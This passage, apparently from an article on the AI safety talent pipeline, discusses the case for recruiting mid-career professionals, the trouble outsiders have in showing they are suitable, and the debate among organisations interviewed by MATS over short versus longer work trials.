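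This has revived the old argument, now as a case for recruiting mid-career professionals. They already have skills that a short fellowship can't teach, as Dewey said of academics, and recruiters have to supply the concern and the knowledge of AI safety. One familiar objection is that an engineer who has managed large teams may know no better than a new graduate which safety problems matter, and the interviewees considered that judgement perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. A distinguished career elsewhere is poor evidence of it if Yudkowsky is right, though a field with established problems has plenty of use for good managers if Christiano is.

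Mid-career outsiders also had trouble showing they were suitable. Organisations relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, and newcomers from other industries had neither. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* blamed this on inexperienced recruiters who were unsure what a good candidate looked like and so favoured people they already knew. The commenter expected the shortage of mid-level and senior people to get worse.

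Some of the organisations MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce somewhat less research. Others wanted longer evaluations, because three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work without close supervision. A person with a senior job and a family could perhaps take four weeks of leave, but would probably have to resign to do a longer trial.
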